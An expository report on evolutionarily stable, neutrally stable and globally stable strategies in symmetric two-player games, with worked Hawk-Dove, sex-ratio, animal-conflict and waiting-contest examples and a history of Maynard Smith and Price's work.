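# Evolutionarily stable, neutrally stable and globally stable strategies in symmetric two-player games

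## Symmetric games and the four stability tests

Evolutionary game theory applies the mathematics of games to populations. The players are animals, people or firms, each with a fixed way of behaving, called a strategy. They meet in pairs, each player receives a payoff from every meeting, and the strategies that earn more become more common. Much of the field studies whether a new strategy will spread or die out when a few members begin to play it in a population that had settled on a single strategy.

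Theorists use four payoff tests for stability. The best known defines an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which does better than any rare newcomer. A neutrally stable strategy (NSS) only has to do at least as well as any rare newcomer. Their global counterparts, the GESS and the GNSS, must also meet these respective standards when newcomers are common.

### Payoffs, mixtures and equilibrium

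When two players each choose from a finite list of pure strategies, two payoff matrices describe the game, A for the player who picks a row and B for the player who picks a column. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) defines the game as symmetric if both players have the same list and B is A with its rows and columns swapped. Such a game is called a symmetric bimatrix game, although A alone is enough to specify it. Entry (i, j) of A is the payoff to strategy i against strategy j. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009) note in *Stable Games and their Dynamics* that it does not matter which player is player 1.

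Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives the usual interpretation of the payoffs. Nearly everyone in a large population plays the same strategy, and nobody reasons about what to do. Members meet in random pairs, with each member equally likely to be drawn. The payoff from a meeting is a gain or loss in fitness, which Weibull takes to mean the number of offspring that survive to reproduce.

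The population has to be large for two reasons. First, a mutant, meaning a member who plays something other than the resident strategy, can't be rarer than one individual. If a resident strategy holds off mutants only while they make up less than 1 per cent of the population, a lone mutant in a population of fifty is too many, because it makes up 2 per cent. Second, in a small group, today's behaviour may change how the same partners behave tomorrow, and the pair would then be playing a different, repeated game. Strategies don't have to be genetic. In a human setting, Weibull reads a stable strategy as a convention, where people who experiment with another strategy do worse than those who keep to the convention, and so have a reason to return to it.

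A player may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each pure strategy, adding up to one. Write x for the resident's list and y for an alternative. The expected payoff to x against y is

x·Ay = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ aᵢⱼ yⱼ,

in which each payoff aᵢⱼ in the table counts in proportion to the chance that x plays its row while y plays its column. The product Ay lists what every pure strategy earns against y, and x·Ay averages that list using x's probabilities.

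The same list of numbers can describe one animal that plays Hawk half the time or a population in which half the animals always play Hawk. *Altruism in groups* (Brunetti, El-Azouzi and Altman, 2014) describes both readings, and *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) adds that any blend of the two works equally well. A randomly drawn opponent plays Hawk with the same probability in each case, so the expected payoffs are the same. According to *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026), deterministic theory does not distinguish between the two cases. So y in x·Ay can stand for a single opponent or the state of a whole population, and the stability tests use the second reading.

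A strategy x is a symmetric Nash equilibrium strategy if it is a best reply to itself:

x·Ax ≥ y·Ax for every y.

A lone deviant therefore cannot gain in a population of x-players. Weibull uses a fixed-point theorem to show that every finite symmetric game has at least one such strategy x.

The equilibrium condition permits ties, so a strategy that only ties with the equilibrium strategy at first can still take over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a simple example in which two players get 2 each if they both choose the first strategy, and 1 each otherwise. Everyone playing the second strategy is an equilibrium, since a lone deviant still gets 1. But two deviants can meet and earn 2 each. The first strategy never earns less than the second, so it takes over.

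### Hawk–Dove

The standard example is a contest between two animals over a prize. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, while a Dove gives way as soon as its opponent attacks. Suppose winning the prize adds 2 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 4. Two Hawks are equally likely to win, so each has an expected payoff of (2 − 4)/2 = −1. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves get 1 each.

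| Payoff to the row player | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Neither pure strategy is a best reply to itself. Hawks earn −1 against each other, but a Dove earns 0 against a Hawk by staying out of fights. Doves earn 1 against each other, but a Hawk earns 2 against a Dove.

So the symmetric equilibrium has to be a mixture. Against a population with Hawk share p, a Hawk earns −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p and a Dove earns 1 − p. The difference, 1 − 2p, is zero only at p = ½, so the equilibrium is half Hawk. For a general prize V and injury cost C, where C exceeds V, *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) derives the difference as (V − Cp)/2, and the equilibrium share of Hawk is V/C. Weibull uses a prize of 4 and a cost of 6, which gives an equilibrium of two thirds Hawk.

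Hawk–Dove also has two asymmetric equilibria in pure strategies, in which one player always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove. The Stanford Encyclopedia's remark that the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies is therefore true only of symmetric equilibria. A single population can play neither of these asymmetric equilibria if its members cannot tell which role they are in.

Against half Hawk, both pure strategies earn ½, and so does every mixture of them. Game theorists call half Hawk an equalizer because every strategy earns the same against it. The Nash condition therefore holds with equality for every mutant, so it gives no reason to expect the population to stay at half Hawk. Stability depends on how half Hawk performs once the population has moved.

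Let x be half Hawk and let y be a population with Hawk share p. The payoff to x is the plain average of what Hawk and Dove earn, 3/2 − 2p. The population's own average payoff is p(2 − 3p) + (1 − p)(1 − p), which simplifies to 1 − 2p². Subtracting,

x·Ay − y·Ay = ½ − 2p + 2p² = 2(½ − p)².

The square is zero at p = ½ and positive everywhere else, so Half Hawk earns more than the population average at every other Hawk share.

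| Hawk share p | Half Hawk earns | Population averages | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The square arises because x's advantage is the product of two factors, one twice the other. The strategy x, half Hawk, plays Hawk more often than the population does by ½ − p, and the gain from playing Hawk instead of Dove is 1 − 2p, which is twice ½ − p. The factors always have the same sign, since x plays Hawk more often than the population when Hawks are scarce and Hawk does better than Dove, and less often when Hawks are too common and it does worse.

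The average payoff is highest, at 1, when everyone is a Dove, and is only 1/2 at the half-Hawk equilibrium. Stability here depends on relative success, and Weibull stresses that it does not in general maximise average fitness.

### Two choices, four tests

All four tests compare x·Ay with y·Ay. They differ in which y the inequality must hold for and whether a tie counts as a failure. These two choices are independent, so there are four combinations.

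| | Strict: x·Ay > y·Ay for every y other than x | Weak: x·Ay ≥ y·Ay for every y |
|---|---|---|
| **y in some neighbourhood of x** | ESS (evolutionarily stable strategy) | NSS (neutrally stable strategy) |
| **y anywhere in the strategy space** | GESS (global evolutionarily stable strategy) | GNSS (global neutrally stable strategy) |

*Poising on Ariadne's thread* (Avramopoulos and Ghost of Helags, 2020) derives all four tests from a single definition in this way. A neighbourhood of x is the set of all strategies within some positive distance of x, however small. In Hawk–Dove, for example, the mixtures between 49 and 51 per cent Hawk form a neighbourhood of half Hawk. Half Hawk passes all four tests because its advantage is positive against every other mixture.

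Why should a neighbourhood have anything to do with rare mutants? Suppose that a share ε of the population plays some mutant strategy m and the rest play x. A random opponent then plays the mixture w = (1 − ε)x + εm. The population's average payoff is (1 − ε) times what residents earn plus ε times what mutants earn, so

x·Aw − w·Aw = ε(x·Aw − m·Aw).

The resident strategy beats the population average exactly when it beats the mutant. If ε is small, w is close to x whatever m is, so the neighbourhood restricts the share of mutants, not how much their strategy differs from the residents'. For example, if 10 per cent of a half-Hawk population become pure Hawks, which is about as large a change of behaviour as the game allows, the Hawk share rises only to 0.55. Residents then earn 0.40 and mutants 0.35.

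The local tests allow a mutant to play any strategy, but they require the resident to withstand it only while it is rare. A mutant's invasion barrier is the population share below which it earns less than the resident. The ESS test places no condition on payoffs above that barrier.

The global tests require the resident to do better than the mutants (or at least as well, in the weak version) whatever share of the population the mutants make up, even when they are nearly all of it. Half Hawk passes here too. For example, in a population of pure Hawks, who earn −1, a lone half-Hawk earns −0.5.

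Weibull describes evolutionary stability as letting no mutant persist, and neutral stability as letting none thrive. A resident fails a strict test if a mutant merely matches its payoff, but fails a weak test only if the mutant earns more. Suppose the list of strategies contains an exact copy of the resident under another name. The copy always ties, so, as *Evolutionary stability and payoff equivalence in an Eisert-Wilkens-Lewenstein quantum game* (2026) observes, the original cannot be an ESS. It may still be neutrally stable.

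All four tests compare x with y, the strategy that the population now plays on average, rather than with the best reply to y. At a Hawk share of 0.55, a pure Dove would earn 0.45, more than the resident's 0.40. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* uses this fact to show that the Hawk–Dove mixture fails a different kind of robustness, which requires the candidate to remain a best reply when the population shifts slightly. This does not contradict the mixture's evolutionary stability, because pure Dove, which gains from the extra Hawks, is not the strategy that introduced them.

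The same fact limits what an ESS can do against several mutants at once. If pure Hawks enter a half-Hawk population at 10 per cent and pure Doves at 5 per cent, the Hawk share becomes 0.525, and residents earn 0.45, Hawks 0.425 and Doves 0.475. The newcomers earn less than the residents on average, but the Doves earn more. Weibull gives a similar example and treats evolutionary stability as a test against one mutation at a time, with time for the population to recover before the next.

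### The older two-part form

Most textbooks introduce the ESS differently, in the form that the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price first gave it. A strategy x is an ESS if it meets two conditions:

1. x·Ax ≥ y·Ax for every y.
2. If x·Ax = y·Ax for some y other than x, then x·Ay > y·Ay.

The first condition is the symmetric Nash equilibrium condition again. It takes priority because, when mutants are rare, almost every meeting is with a resident, so a strategy's average payoff depends almost entirely on what it earns against x. The second condition is a tie-break for when a mutant earns exactly as much against residents as residents earn against each other. In that case, the resident must earn more against mutants than mutants earn against each other. For an NSS, the resident only has to earn at least as much in the tie-break.

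In Hawk–Dove, every mutant ties under the first condition, so stability depends on the second, which requires 2(½ − p)² > 0. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the second strategy also ties with its mutant under the first condition, but under the second it gets 1 and the mutant gets 2, so it is not even neutrally stable.

A third version uses invasion barriers. In *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026), x is an ESS if for every mutant there is a positive barrier such that x earns strictly more than the mutant in the mixed population whenever the mutant's share is below it. *Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) calls this version "first principle", the two-part form "Maynard-Smith-Price" and the version in the table above "neighbourhood". For games with finitely many pure strategies, all three pick out the same strategies. The proof, given later, must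 show that the barriers cannot shrink towards zero across mutants, because if they did, no single neighbourhood would work for all mutants.

This section starts from the neighbourhood version because changing a single phrase extends it to the global tests. The two-part form is harder to extend, as Avramopoulos and Ghost of Helags point out. Its tie-break applies only to mutants that are also best replies to x, whereas a global test must cover all mutants.

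### Strategy, state and a second GESS

Some authors end the four names with "strategy" and others with "state". Hofbauer and Sandholm use both words, and *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines all four notions as states. With one population and random pairwise meetings, the only difference is that a strategy describes an individual's probabilities while a state describes a population's shares, and the inequalities are identical.

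"Global" can also mislead because it has two meanings. The paper on the quantum game correctly describes even the ordinary ESS as a global criterion because its definition admits every mutant in the strategy set, not just those resembling the resident. In GESS, "global" refers to how common the mutant may be. In that sense, Avramopoulos (2018), in *On incremental deployability*, calls the ESS the local version of a GESS.

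A few papers use the abbreviation GESS for something else. Brunetti and colleagues use it to mean "Group Equilibrium Stable Strategy". In their model, the population consists of several groups and individuals still meet in pairs, but each group maximises a payoff that its members share. They have social insects in mind, among which the individual that fights or forages is often not the one that reproduces.

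## From animal fights and sex ratios to a definition

The ESS began as an explanation of why males of the same species often have weapons poorly suited to killing each other, or don't use the deadly ones they have. This was a puzzle because the winner of a fight over mates or territory tends to leave more offspring, so one might expect natural selection to favour the deadliest possible weapons and animals that use them. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, gave three examples. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash antlers furiously, but hold back when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to aim them at each other.

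It is debatable how common such restraint is. Darwin's accounts of animal combat contain no hint of it. The reviewer in "Evolution and Theory of Games" (*London Review of Books*) thought that the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who discovered restrained fighting, had probably exaggerated its importance, but did not doubt that some species fight this way.

The accepted explanation was that restraint is good for the species. Julian Huxley argued in 1956 that dangerous weapons are rare because their use would endanger the species' survival. But a snake that bit its wrestling partners would win more fights and father more young, so its habit would spread even if the species suffered. Huxley's explanation works only if selection between groups outweighs selection within them, which Maynard Smith and Price thought likely only in rather special circumstances. They wanted to show that restraint benefits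 the individual animal.

Whether it does depends on what the other animals do. Biting pays among wrestlers, but it may not pay among animals that bite back.

### Sex ratios as a game

The first biologists to borrow from game theory treated species as the players. Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, proposed in 1958 that relations between species might be understood as games of skill, as Sigmund (2005) recounts in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*. A few years later Richard Lewontin described a species playing against nature, with survival as the payoff. He argued that the species should adopt the "maximin" strategy, the one whose worst-case chance of survival is highest. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, objected that this tacitly assumes group selection. Neither game includes competition between members of one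 population, where the success of a strategy depends on how many others use it.

Work on sex ratios already had that ingredient. In 1930, Fisher explained why most species produce sons and daughters in roughly equal numbers. Suppose males are scarce. Every child has one father and one mother, so the average male has more offspring than the average female, and parents who tend to have sons get more grandchildren. The tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. The same reasoning favours daughters when females are scarce. Robert MacArthur took a similar approach in 1965 and, according to Maynard Smith, looked for a sex ratio that was evolutionarily stable in exactly the later sense, though without referring to game theory.

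William Hamilton, a British biologist, made the connection explicit in 1967 while studying small insects and mites that produce far more daughters than sons. Fisher's argument depends on sons competing for mates across the whole population. But in many of these species, one or a few mothers lay their eggs in a single host, such as a fly pupa. The young mate with each other there, and only the daughters leave to look for new hosts. An extra son therefore mostly takes matings from his own brothers.

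Suppose that exactly two mothers use each host and lay equally many eggs. One makes a fraction x of her eggs sons, and the other a fraction x₀. The first mother's sons are x/(x + x₀) of the males on the host, so they can expect to inseminate that share of all the daughters, of whom there are 2 − x − x₀ (counting one mother's brood as 1). Adding her own daughters gives her fitness:

(1 − x) + (2 − x − x₀) · x/(x + x₀) = 1 + 2x/(x + x₀) − 2x.

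Here are the payoffs for two ratios, Fisher's one half and a more female-biased quarter.

| Fitness of the row mother | Other mother has ¼ sons | Other mother has ½ sons |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ sons | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| ½ sons | 1.33 | 1.00 |

When the two types share a host, the mother with half sons gets 1.33 and the mother with a quarter sons gets 1.17. No other ratio can outscore one half on a shared host, but whether a type spreads depends on its average payoff over all hosts. A mother with a quarter sons gets 1.50 beside another of her type and 1.17 beside a mother with half sons. With the same companions, a mother with half sons gets 1.33 and 1.00. The quarter type gets one sixth more in both cases, so if mothers pair at random it spreads whether it is rare or common.

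The same is true against any other ratio y. The advantage of a quarter over y is 8(y − ¼)²/(1 + 4y), which is positive for every y other than a quarter. It is the same whether the other mother on the host plays a quarter or y, so it does not depend on how common either type is. This result requires random pairing. If mothers with half sons shared hosts mostly with the quarter type, they would do better than in the table, and could spread when the two types were equally common.

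Hamilton called a ratio with this property "unbeatable". For n mothers to a host, he found that it was (n − 1)/2n, which gives a third for three mothers and approaches Fisher's half as n grows. For a single mother it gives zero, meaning that she should produce only enough sons to fertilise her daughters. These formulas are based on counting grandchildren and leave out the details of inheritance. When Hamilton simulated two mothers per host with explicit genes, the unbeatable ratio fell between 0.205 and 0.215 instead of at 0.25, and he could not explain the difference.

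Hamilton did not give a general definition of "unbeatable" in 1967. Sigmund (2002), in *William D. Hamilton's Work in Evolutionary Game Theory*, quotes his later definition, which requires that no alternative strategy can increase, whatever its starting frequency in a mixture. Like the global tests, this definition sets a requirement at every frequency.

### Price's manuscript

Meanwhile George Price, an American with a doctorate in chemistry, had left an engineering job at IBM at the age of 44 and moved to London in 1967 to work on evolution. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, describes his interest in deer antlers, which cost the animal a great deal to grow and yet are poor weapons against another deer, because a set of branching antlers is also a good shield. In August 1968 Price sent the journal *Nature* a manuscript called "Antlers, Intraspecific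 Combat, and Altruism". *Nature* accepted it on 7 February 1969 on condition that he shorten it, and he never sent a shorter version. (Sigmund's 2005 account puts the submission in 1970, which the date of acceptance rules out.)

The referee was John Maynard Smith, an aircraft engineer turned biologist. He told the story in a 1997 interview with Richard Dawkins (Web of Stories, *My first encounters with game theory, courtesy of George Price*). In the 50-page manuscript, Price argued in words that animals avoid escalating fights because their opponent might retaliate. Maynard Smith liked it, and advised *Nature* to ask for an abstract and suggest another journal for the full paper. About a year later he spent three months in Chicago, where he taught himself enough game theory to test Price's argument with a mathematical model.

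In Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, Maynard Smith recalled working out the conditions for an ESS there and inventing the Hawk–Dove game, whose names came from the politics of the Vietnam War. When he wrote up the work, he looked for Price's paper to cite it, found that it had never been published, and tracked Price down in London. Their joint paper took about three more years. Price wanted more mathematics, and Maynard Smith had to learn some programming because they could not solve the model by algebra. Price had also become intensely religious and, according to Frank, objected to "Dove" because of its religious meaning, so the peaceful animal in the 1973 paper is a Mouse.

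Accounts of who deserves the credit differ, and Maynard Smith himself gave different ones. In a 1972 book he wrote that any credit for the idea belonged to Price. In the 1997 Web of Stories interview, in the part titled *Publishing a paper with George Price*, he said that introducing game theory and defining the ESS were his own contributions. He said that if Price had published, he would have cited him instead of making him a co-author. He added that Price needed publications much more than he did.

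Frank warns against reading the 1972 tribute too literally, but counts Price among the first to see the theory in broad outline. Frank had searched for the "Antlers" manuscript without success. Harman later found it and argues, in *Birth of the first ESS* (2011), that it prompted the work that led to the first ESS. According to the profile *Death of an Altruist*, Price was the first to apply game theory to animal conflicts. In *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, the mathematician Christopher Zeeman jointly credited Maynard Smith and Price with bringing game theory into the study of animal behaviour.

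Part of the disagreement comes from treating several ideas as one. The argument from retaliation was Price's, although John Price, who was no relation, published a similar explanation in 1969, in which yielding is the better choice when nobody else yields and the worse one when everybody else does. The formal definition seems to be Maynard Smith's, and none of these accounts shows otherwise. The search for a strategy that no rival can displace goes back to Hamilton and MacArthur, and the 1973 paper acknowledges both. Sigmund notes that Maynard Smith knew Hamilton's sex-ratio work early because he had examined Hamilton's doctoral thesis in 1963. Hamilton did not at first see that this work applied to fighting. He told Frank that he came to see it only gradually, as Price kept explaining that the problem might have a solution much like Hamilton's unbeatable sex ratio.

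### What the definition required

Game theory had dealt with people who reason about each other, but in Maynard Smith and Price's theory natural selection replaces reason (Maynard Smith 1989, *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*). This made game theory easier to apply in one respect. A theorist of human conflict has to place money, injury and death on a single scale of preference, while for animals every outcome can be measured by its contribution to reproductive success.

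The 1973 paper defines an ESS twice. Under the rough definition, near the beginning, a strategy is an ESS if no mutant would have higher fitness when most of the population adopts it, so a mutant may tie. The precise definition, two pages later, is the two-part form given earlier in this report, with its strict tie-break. Maynard Smith and Price included the tie-break because a mutant that ties with the residents can become more common by chance, until meetings between two mutants are no longer rare.

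Neither version covers what happens when the mutant is common, which is where an ESS differs from Hamilton's unbeatable strategy. Sigmund's 2002 paper explains the difference by listing four possible outcomes between two strategies: they may coexist, one may displace the other from any mixture, each may resist invasion by the other, or they may be exactly equal. A strategy that always displaces the other is unbeatable. When each resists invasion, both are ESSs, but neither is unbeatable because either would lose if it started out rare enough.

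Sigmund's *The Emergence of Evolutionary Stability* gives two reasons why biologists took up the weaker idea. The first is that a new mutant is bound to be rare in a large, well-mixed population, so the weaker requirement is the natural one there. Hamilton was used to thinking about small local groups, in which a mutant can be common from the start. The second reason, probably more important, is that Maynard Smith stated his definition plainly and applied it to contests between pairs, much like the standard examples of game theory, whereas Hamilton's idea was almost hidden among the many others in his article. Sigmund also recalls that the ESS had a famous advocate in Dawkins, who gave it a whole chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976).

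The definition does not guarantee that a game has an ESS. In an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper, the mathematician John Haigh proved that every game with two pure strategies has one, apart from trivial cases in which payoffs coincide. With three pure strategies there may be none, and his example was this:

| Payoff to the row player | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
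| Strategy 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

No pure strategy is a best reply to itself, since strategy 2 does better against 1, strategy 3 against 2, and strategy 1 against 3. Haigh also ruled out every mixture of two strategies. The only remaining candidate plays the three strategies with probabilities 11/37, 17/37 and 9/37. Every strategy earns 106/37 against it, so its evolutionary stability depends on the tie-break condition. It fails that condition because it earns 82/37, or about 2.2, against strategy 3, while strategy 3 earns 3 against itself.

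The candidate therefore strictly loses the tie-break. Haigh pointed out that the game would still have no solution if the tie-break allowed equality. This weaker condition now defines an NSS, so the idea is almost as old as the ESS.

### Five ways to fight

Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests on a computer to find out whether restraint could benefit the individual. Two animals take turns, and on each turn an animal can fight conventionally (C), fight dangerously (D) or retreat. For the snakes, C would be wrestling and D would be biting. If an animal retreats, the contest ends and its opponent wins. A seriously injured animal always retreats.

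They programmed five strategies.

- Mouse never plays D. It retreats as soon as its opponent does, before it can suffer a serious injury.
- Hawk always plays D, until it suffers a serious injury or the opponent retreats.
- Bully plays D at the start and whenever the opponent plays C. It answers D with C, and retreats if the opponent plays D a second time.
- Retaliator plays C, but answers D with D.
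- Prober-Retaliator usually plays C but occasionally tries a D. It goes back to C if the opponent hits back, and keeps playing D if the opponent does not. It also answers D with D.

A contest between two peaceful animals ends when one retreats after a set number of moves. All the animals are equally strong, and none remembers earlier contests.

Each D had a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious injury. A Prober-Retaliator tried a D with probability 0.05 at the opening or after a C, and both retaliating strategies always hit back if they could. An animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury, and lost 2 for a scratch from each D that did not seriously injure it. Animals that escaped serious injury also gained up to 20 points for the time and energy saved by a short contest. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings of the five strategies,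 including each strategy against itself. The average payoffs were as follows.

| Payoff to the row strategy | Hawk | Bully | Mouse | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −19.5 | 74.6 | 80.0 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 41.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| Mouse | 19.5 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 57.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 59.4 | 56.7 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

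Each column shows how every strategy does when nearly everyone plays the strategy named at the top. Hawk is not an ESS, because in a population of Hawks a Hawk averages −19.5, while a Mouse gets 19.5 by running away at once. Mouse is not an ESS because three other strategies exploit it, and Bully is not because Hawks and both kinds of retaliator do better against Bullies than Bullies do. No strategy earns more against Retaliators than the 29.0 that Retaliators earn against each other. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator is an ESS and that Prober-Retaliator is almost one, since only Retaliator does better against Prober-Retaliators than they do against each other, by 23.1 to 21.9. They expected a population to consist mainly of these two types, and took this as emphatic support for limited war.

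As they acknowledged, the result depends on the chance of injury and the payoffs. If each D caused a serious injury 90 per cent of the time, striking first would decide most contests and Hawk would be an ESS. The same would happen if retreating unhurt carried the same penalty as an injury, as it might for an animal that fights only once in its life. A heavier penalty for injury, such as −500, would favour caution more strongly.

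### The table under the four tests

Maynard Smith and Price noted that Mouse does as well against Retaliator as Retaliator does against itself. This tie matters under their precise definition, though not under their rough one, because the second condition then requires Retaliator to earn more against Mouse than Mouse earns against itself. Both earn 29.0, so Retaliator is not an ESS.

Retaliator and Mouse tie because neither ever attacks first, so they behave identically in each other's company. The tie is therefore not an accident of sampling. Retaliator does pass the weak tie-break, and every other mutant earns less than 29.0 against Retaliator, so Retaliator is an NSS. Any mixture of Retaliator with a small enough share of Mouse is also an NSS.

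In a population with a share m of Mouse and the rest Retaliator, a Retaliator earns 29.0 and a rare Prober-Retaliator earns 56.7m + 26.9(1 − m). The two are equal at m = 2.1/29.8, or 7.0 per cent, which matches the figure in the 1973 paper. Above that share, Prober-Retaliators spread because their occasional attacks gain them more against Mice than they lose by provoking Retaliators. Bullies can enter at 25 per cent Mouse, and Hawks at 48 per cent. Once Prober-Retaliators have replaced Retaliators, they can remain established with fewer Mice, down to about 4 per cent. Maynard Smith and Price thought it realistic to assume some Mice, because young, old, sick and injured animals would behave like Mice whatever their genes.

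Retaliator also fails the weaker of the two global tests. In a population of Hawks it earns −22.3, less than the Hawks' own −19.5, because it always lets the Hawk strike first. When Retaliators and Hawks are the only types, Retaliators do worse only when Hawks make up more than 94 per cent of the population. But Retaliator would also earn less than the average in a population of 90 per cent Mice and 10 per cent Prober-Retaliators, 28.4 compared with 30.4.

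The table does contain an ESS, a mixture of Hawk and Bully that the 1973 paper does not mention. Bullies do better than Hawks when Hawks are common, because they retreat at the second blow, and worse when Bullies are common. The two earn the same, an average of 20.4, when Hawks make up 33.1/57.5 of the population (57.6 per cent) and Bullies 42.4 per cent. Rare mutants of the other three types would earn less: 19.5 for a Mouse, 13.6 for a Prober-Retaliator and 11.4 for a Retaliator. Any other mixture of Hawk and Bully, with a share q of Hawk, earns as much against the resident mixture as the resident does, but the resident earns 57.5(0.576 − q)² more against that mixture than the mixture earns against itself.

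No other strategy in the table is an ESS. Two pure strategies can appear together in a mixed ESS only if they earn more in total against each other than against themselves. Otherwise the population could shift from one towards the other without disadvantage. Retaliator fails this condition with all four other strategies, and Hawk fails it with Prober-Retaliator. In each remaining combination, either no mixture gives all its strategies the same payoff, as an equilibrium requires, or a strategy outside the mixture can invade.

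However, the Hawk–Bully mixture is not globally stable. Against a population of Retaliators it earns −5.4, while the Retaliators earn 29.0. Its invasion barrier is 21 per cent against Retaliators and 19.5 per cent against Prober-Retaliators.

| Strategy | ESS | NSS | GESS | GNSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57.6% Hawk, 42.4% Bully | yes | yes | no | no |
| Retaliator | no | yes | no | no |
| Retaliator with under 7% Mouse | no | yes | no | no |
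| Hawk, Mouse, Bully or Prober-Retaliator alone | no | no | no | no |

So the table gives less support to limited war than Maynard Smith and Price believed. A population of Retaliators does resist Hawks, as they said. But a population that starts with mostly Hawks and Bullies can stay that way. A few Retaliators entering it would die out, because restraint benefits an individual only once enough others practise it.

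That second outcome depends on fine details of the payoffs. *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies* (Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues, 1981) studies the same five characters with simpler payoffs, built from the value of the prize and the penalties for injury and lost time. It uses the replicator dynamic, an equation in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. In this version a Retaliator earns exactly as much as a Hawk against both Hawks and Bullies, so Retaliators can enter the Hawk–Bully mixture and it is no longer an ESS. In the 1973 simulation a Retaliator earns 2.8 points less than a Hawk against Hawks and 17.5 less against Bullies, and this shortfall prevents Retaliators from invading the mixture.

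Schuster and colleagues found Retaliator stable whenever the prize was worth more than the time lost in a long contest, but they confirmed that it does not attract nearby populations that contain some Mice, a weakness Zeeman had already analysed in detail. Random fluctuations can let Mice accumulate until other strategies invade, and the population may then go through a full cycle back to Retaliator. If the prize was worth less than the lost time, every population containing both Retaliators and Bullies approached the same mixture of the two.

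### Waiting contests

Retaliation explains why animals with dangerous weapons hold back, but not how they settle a contest in which nobody gets hurt. Maynard Smith and Price assumed that the animal prepared to go on longer wins. Suppose the prize is worth v, and each animal chooses in advance the greatest loss of time and energy, m, that it will accept. If the two choose m₁ and m₂, with m₁ the larger, the contest ends when the second animal gives up, and by then both have lost m₂. The first animal wins the prize and gets v − m₂ overall, while the second gets −m₂.

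No fixed choice of m is stable. If everyone chooses the same m, a mutant willing to go slightly further wins every contest. Two residents share the wins equally and average v/2 − m, so if m exceeds v/2, a mutant that leaves at once and gets 0 also does better than they do.

A stable strategy has to be unpredictable. Maynard Smith found it by looking for a distribution of m against which every waiting time earns the same. Suppose that your opponent is still there. Waiting a little longer, at a cost of dx, brings in v if the opponent leaves in that interval. You are indifferent if the chance of this is dx/v, so the opponent must leave at a constant rate of 1/v, however long it has already stayed. The distribution with that property has the density

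p(x) = (1/v) exp(−x/v).

Short waits are the most common, very long ones occasionally occur, and the average limit is v. Because leaving at once gains nothing, every other choice also gains nothing on average. Waiting reduces each animal's payoff by v/2 on average, which exactly cancels an even chance of winning v. Maynard Smith interpreted v as the advantage of winning over losing. For two birds that want the same territory, v is the difference between breeding there and breeding in the next-best place. The result would seem absurd if v were instead the energy in a piece of food, since a population that burned all its food in contests would starve.

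Since every mutant ties against this strategy, its stability depends entirely on the tie-break, as it did for half Hawk. Maynard Smith checked it against mutants with a fixed limit m and found that the resident's advantage is

2v exp(−m/v) − 3v/2 + m.

This is always positive, and its lowest value is about 0.19v, when m is about 0.69v. One can extend the result to mixed mutants. Let Sₓ(t) be the probability that an animal playing the resident strategy x is still waiting when the cost reaches t, and let S_y(t) be the corresponding share of a population y. The terms in v cancel, because each contest awards exactly one prize, and what remains is

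x·Ay − y·Ay = ∫ [Sₓ(t) − S_y(t)]² dt,

taken over all costs t from zero upwards. A squared difference appears again, as in Hawk–Dove, and the total is positive for every population whose waiting times differ from the resident's (and have a finite average). Nothing in the calculation requires y to be close to x. Although the contest has infinitely many pure strategies, its solution therefore meets the standard of a GESS, which is more than Maynard Smith's definition asked of it.

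Waiting times in a stable population must therefore vary, either between animals or from contest to contest. Maynard Smith also concluded that an animal should display at constant intensity, because an opponent could exploit any sign of how long it intends to stay. Biologists later looked for such patterns in the field.

The random waiting strategy is stable only against the strategies considered so far, and Maynard Smith showed that adding a conditional strategy can make it unstable. Suppose both animals can see some difference between them, such as which arrived first, that has no effect on who would win a long contest. They can then follow a rule in which the first to arrive is prepared to wait longer than the prize v is worth and the second leaves at once. Two animals that follow this rule waste no time on each other, and each earns v/2 on average. A rare follower of the rule earns nothing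 on average against animals that use the random strategy, which is also what those animals earn against each other. But the random strategy earns at most v/e, or about 0.37v, against a follower, which is less than the v/2 that followers earn against each other. The random strategy therefore fails the tie-break and is no longer stable.

Maynard Smith showed that the new rule is stable against every strategy that ignores who came first. It only ties with a variant that would wait even longer when first, because no first arrival ever has to wait when everyone uses one of these two strategies.

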